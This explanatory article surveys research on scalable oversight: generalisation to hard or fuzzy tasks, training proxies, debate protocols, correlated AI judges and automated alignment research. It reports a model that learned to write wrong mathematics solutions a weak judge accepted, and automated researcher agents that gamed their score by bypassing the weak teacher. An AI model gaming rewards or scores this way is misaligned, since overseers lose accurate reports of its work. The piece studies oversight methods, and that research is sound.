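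These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between what people find hard and what models find hard, so a set of "hard" college questions may include many that are easy for a model. The human measure of difficulty is closer to the overseer's problem, which is whether the labels people can supply will help on problems they can't label. But if the unlabelled problems are also much harder for the model, the newer result is the better guide. That result is limited to models of up to 14 billion parameters that learned by imitation, and reinforcement learning may carry over better to harder problems.

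In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy examples usually improved performance on harder ones in the same representation, and GRPO generalised best. But when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative, although a two-stage training plan helped. Going from calculations in code to judgements in prose changes the representation as well as the difficulty.

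Transfer may also depend on telling the model what counts as success. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a model on coding rules that software can easily check, then tested it on rules that are harder to check. When the researchers replaced the specific rule in each training instruction with a general request to find problems, the model scored zero on the hard rules. The scoring may exaggerate the effect, because it required the model to identify the right kind of problem. Still, the result matters for fuzzy tasks, because nobody can write such a rule for them.

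### Validating a training proxy

In response to Amodei's argument, Bowkis and colleagues agree that models perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but they attribute this to how the models were trained. People can judge writing reliably enough to give useful feedback, so models can learn it from human ratings or AI critiques. On this view, success at writing is little evidence that training on checkable tasks will produce good judgement where human feedback is unreliable. The chat experiments by Yin and colleagues fit this explanation, because gains on open-ended requests levelled off without a reward model.

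Developers could instead train on a task that resembles the one they care about but is easier to score. Bowkis and colleagues call these the training proxy and the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that learned to predict those results might also learn what makes models honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model could become excellent at the proxy without getting better at the true task.

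The same problem arises with the ambulance station. A developer could train a model on optimisation problems with known best values and hope it also learns to choose sensible objectives. A rise from 60 to 90 per cent on the training problems would not show whether that had happened. Someone would have to grade the model's choices, and if people could do that well, the developer could train on their grades and wouldn't need the proxy problems.

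Generalisation could still succeed, and Amodei could be right about every task he listed. But an overseer who can't score the true task can't confirm this before relying on the model. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward: researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict when it will happen, or find better ways to evaluate the true task.

### Splitting a task into parts

Scalable oversight refers to methods for improving supervision of tasks that people can't judge well on their own. Many of them split a task into smaller questions, such as how many households in Chicago own a piano.

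Debate is meant to find the question that matters most. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the AI Security Institute's paper, proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. If one model argued that Steve gets ten planks, the other could point out that this total requires joining offcuts. The judge would then only have to decide whether two joined offcuts count as a plank.

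Bowkis and colleagues point out that, with these methods, some of the smaller questions still call for judgement. To assess whether a new model is safe, for instance, someone has to decide how much they can infer about it from an experiment on a different model. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the researchers consider it an open question how often this is true.

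The other gap appears when someone combines the separate answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer initially puts the chance that a new model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) at 10 per cent. Ten papers each report a reassuring result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is.

1. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds against scheming by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 530,000.
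2. Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as an honest one.
3. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 90. Further papers that share the assumption would barely lower it.

All ten papers can be correct given the assumption they share, and the overall conclusion can still be far too confident. In practice, people may not have identified that assumption.

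AI judges are an example of correlated evidence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors when several copies of one model vote. For Qwen3 models on one benchmark, it was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that the copies always erred together. Juries from different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge.

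### Experiments with hidden answers

Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers they know but hide from the models and judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate in training. A Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so the training used no answer key.

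Without debate, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the same model also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent with an answer key.

Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap and, more importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because on a task with no known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training. The method needed a 150-word limit on the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

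*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker judge assess code and logic puzzles. The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just repeating it. A single critique provided most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers say they have not tested the approach on fuzzier tasks.

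Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models. The 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, then chose again after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Judges | Arguments | Before | After |
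|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Individual people | One adviser, who may be wrong | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Debate clearly helped people more than a single adviser did, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is a weak signal for training when chance alone would give 50 per cent. The starting figure was low partly because the study aimed for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. The group vote did better, perhaps because different people are less likely to make the same mistakes than copies of one model are.

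In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models look for the point where they disagree and may change their answers. On difficult expert questions, weaker models judged correctly 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent with ordinary debate. The researchers assume both models are trying to find the truth. If both settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it, much as a shared misreading passes a cross-format agreement check.

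All of these questions have definite answers, so the results do not show that debate works on fuzzy tasks. Jan Leike of Anthropic writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two better test beds: giving non-experts tasks that only experts can judge, and using research questions that scientists settled after the model's training data ends. In an earlier talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described a third option, inserting a mistake into an existing answer. The altered version is almost certainly worse, even if nobody knows how good the original was. A model trained on code with inserted bugs missed fewer of them, but people who used its critiques did not become clearly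 better at spotting faulty code.

### The case of safety research

AI companies increasingly use models to do research, including safety research. Some of this work can be scored with a clear number. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's flawed answers. Their score was the share of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers that they closed. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

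Some agents gamed the score. One bypassed the weak teacher by having the strong model choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, while the researchers kept another hidden. The leading method improved the score on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. People chose the varied set of benchmarks, and this variety was essential because the improvement did not generalise when agents worked on only one.

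| Part of the research | What software can score | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a weak model's answers | Accuracy against hidden labels | Whether a small model is a good stand-in for a human supervisor |
| Reducing deception | Results on a hidden benchmark | Whether the benchmark captures the deception that matters |
| Writing and running an experiment | Whether the code passes its tests | What the result says about a deployed model |
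| Deciding whether a model is safe | Nothing directly | How all the evidence fits together |

Research on making models more capable has less of this problem, because a benchmark usually measures the ability that developers want. Safety researchers want to know whether a model will do serious harm once deployed, and they can't safely deploy it to find out. Physicists eventually gave up the ether because experiments contradicted it, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that in safety research the experiment that exposes a mistake could be a catastrophe.

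They expect mistakes in AI-written research to be especially hard to catch. Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Models may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about part of this work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that much safety research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects conceptual work to be harder to evaluate, because people check it mainly by thinking about it, but he hopes automated experiments will help there too.

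Leike also thinks the problem is manageable. He says researchers can still read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, and that judgements of taste take up little of his team's time. If models are bad at judging which ideas are promising, they could try many more ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. A reader's comment below his post objects that researchers make small judgements throughout their work, including what to plot and which patterns to report, so no one can check them all separately. Repeating an experiment with copies of the same model would also tend to repeat its mistakes.
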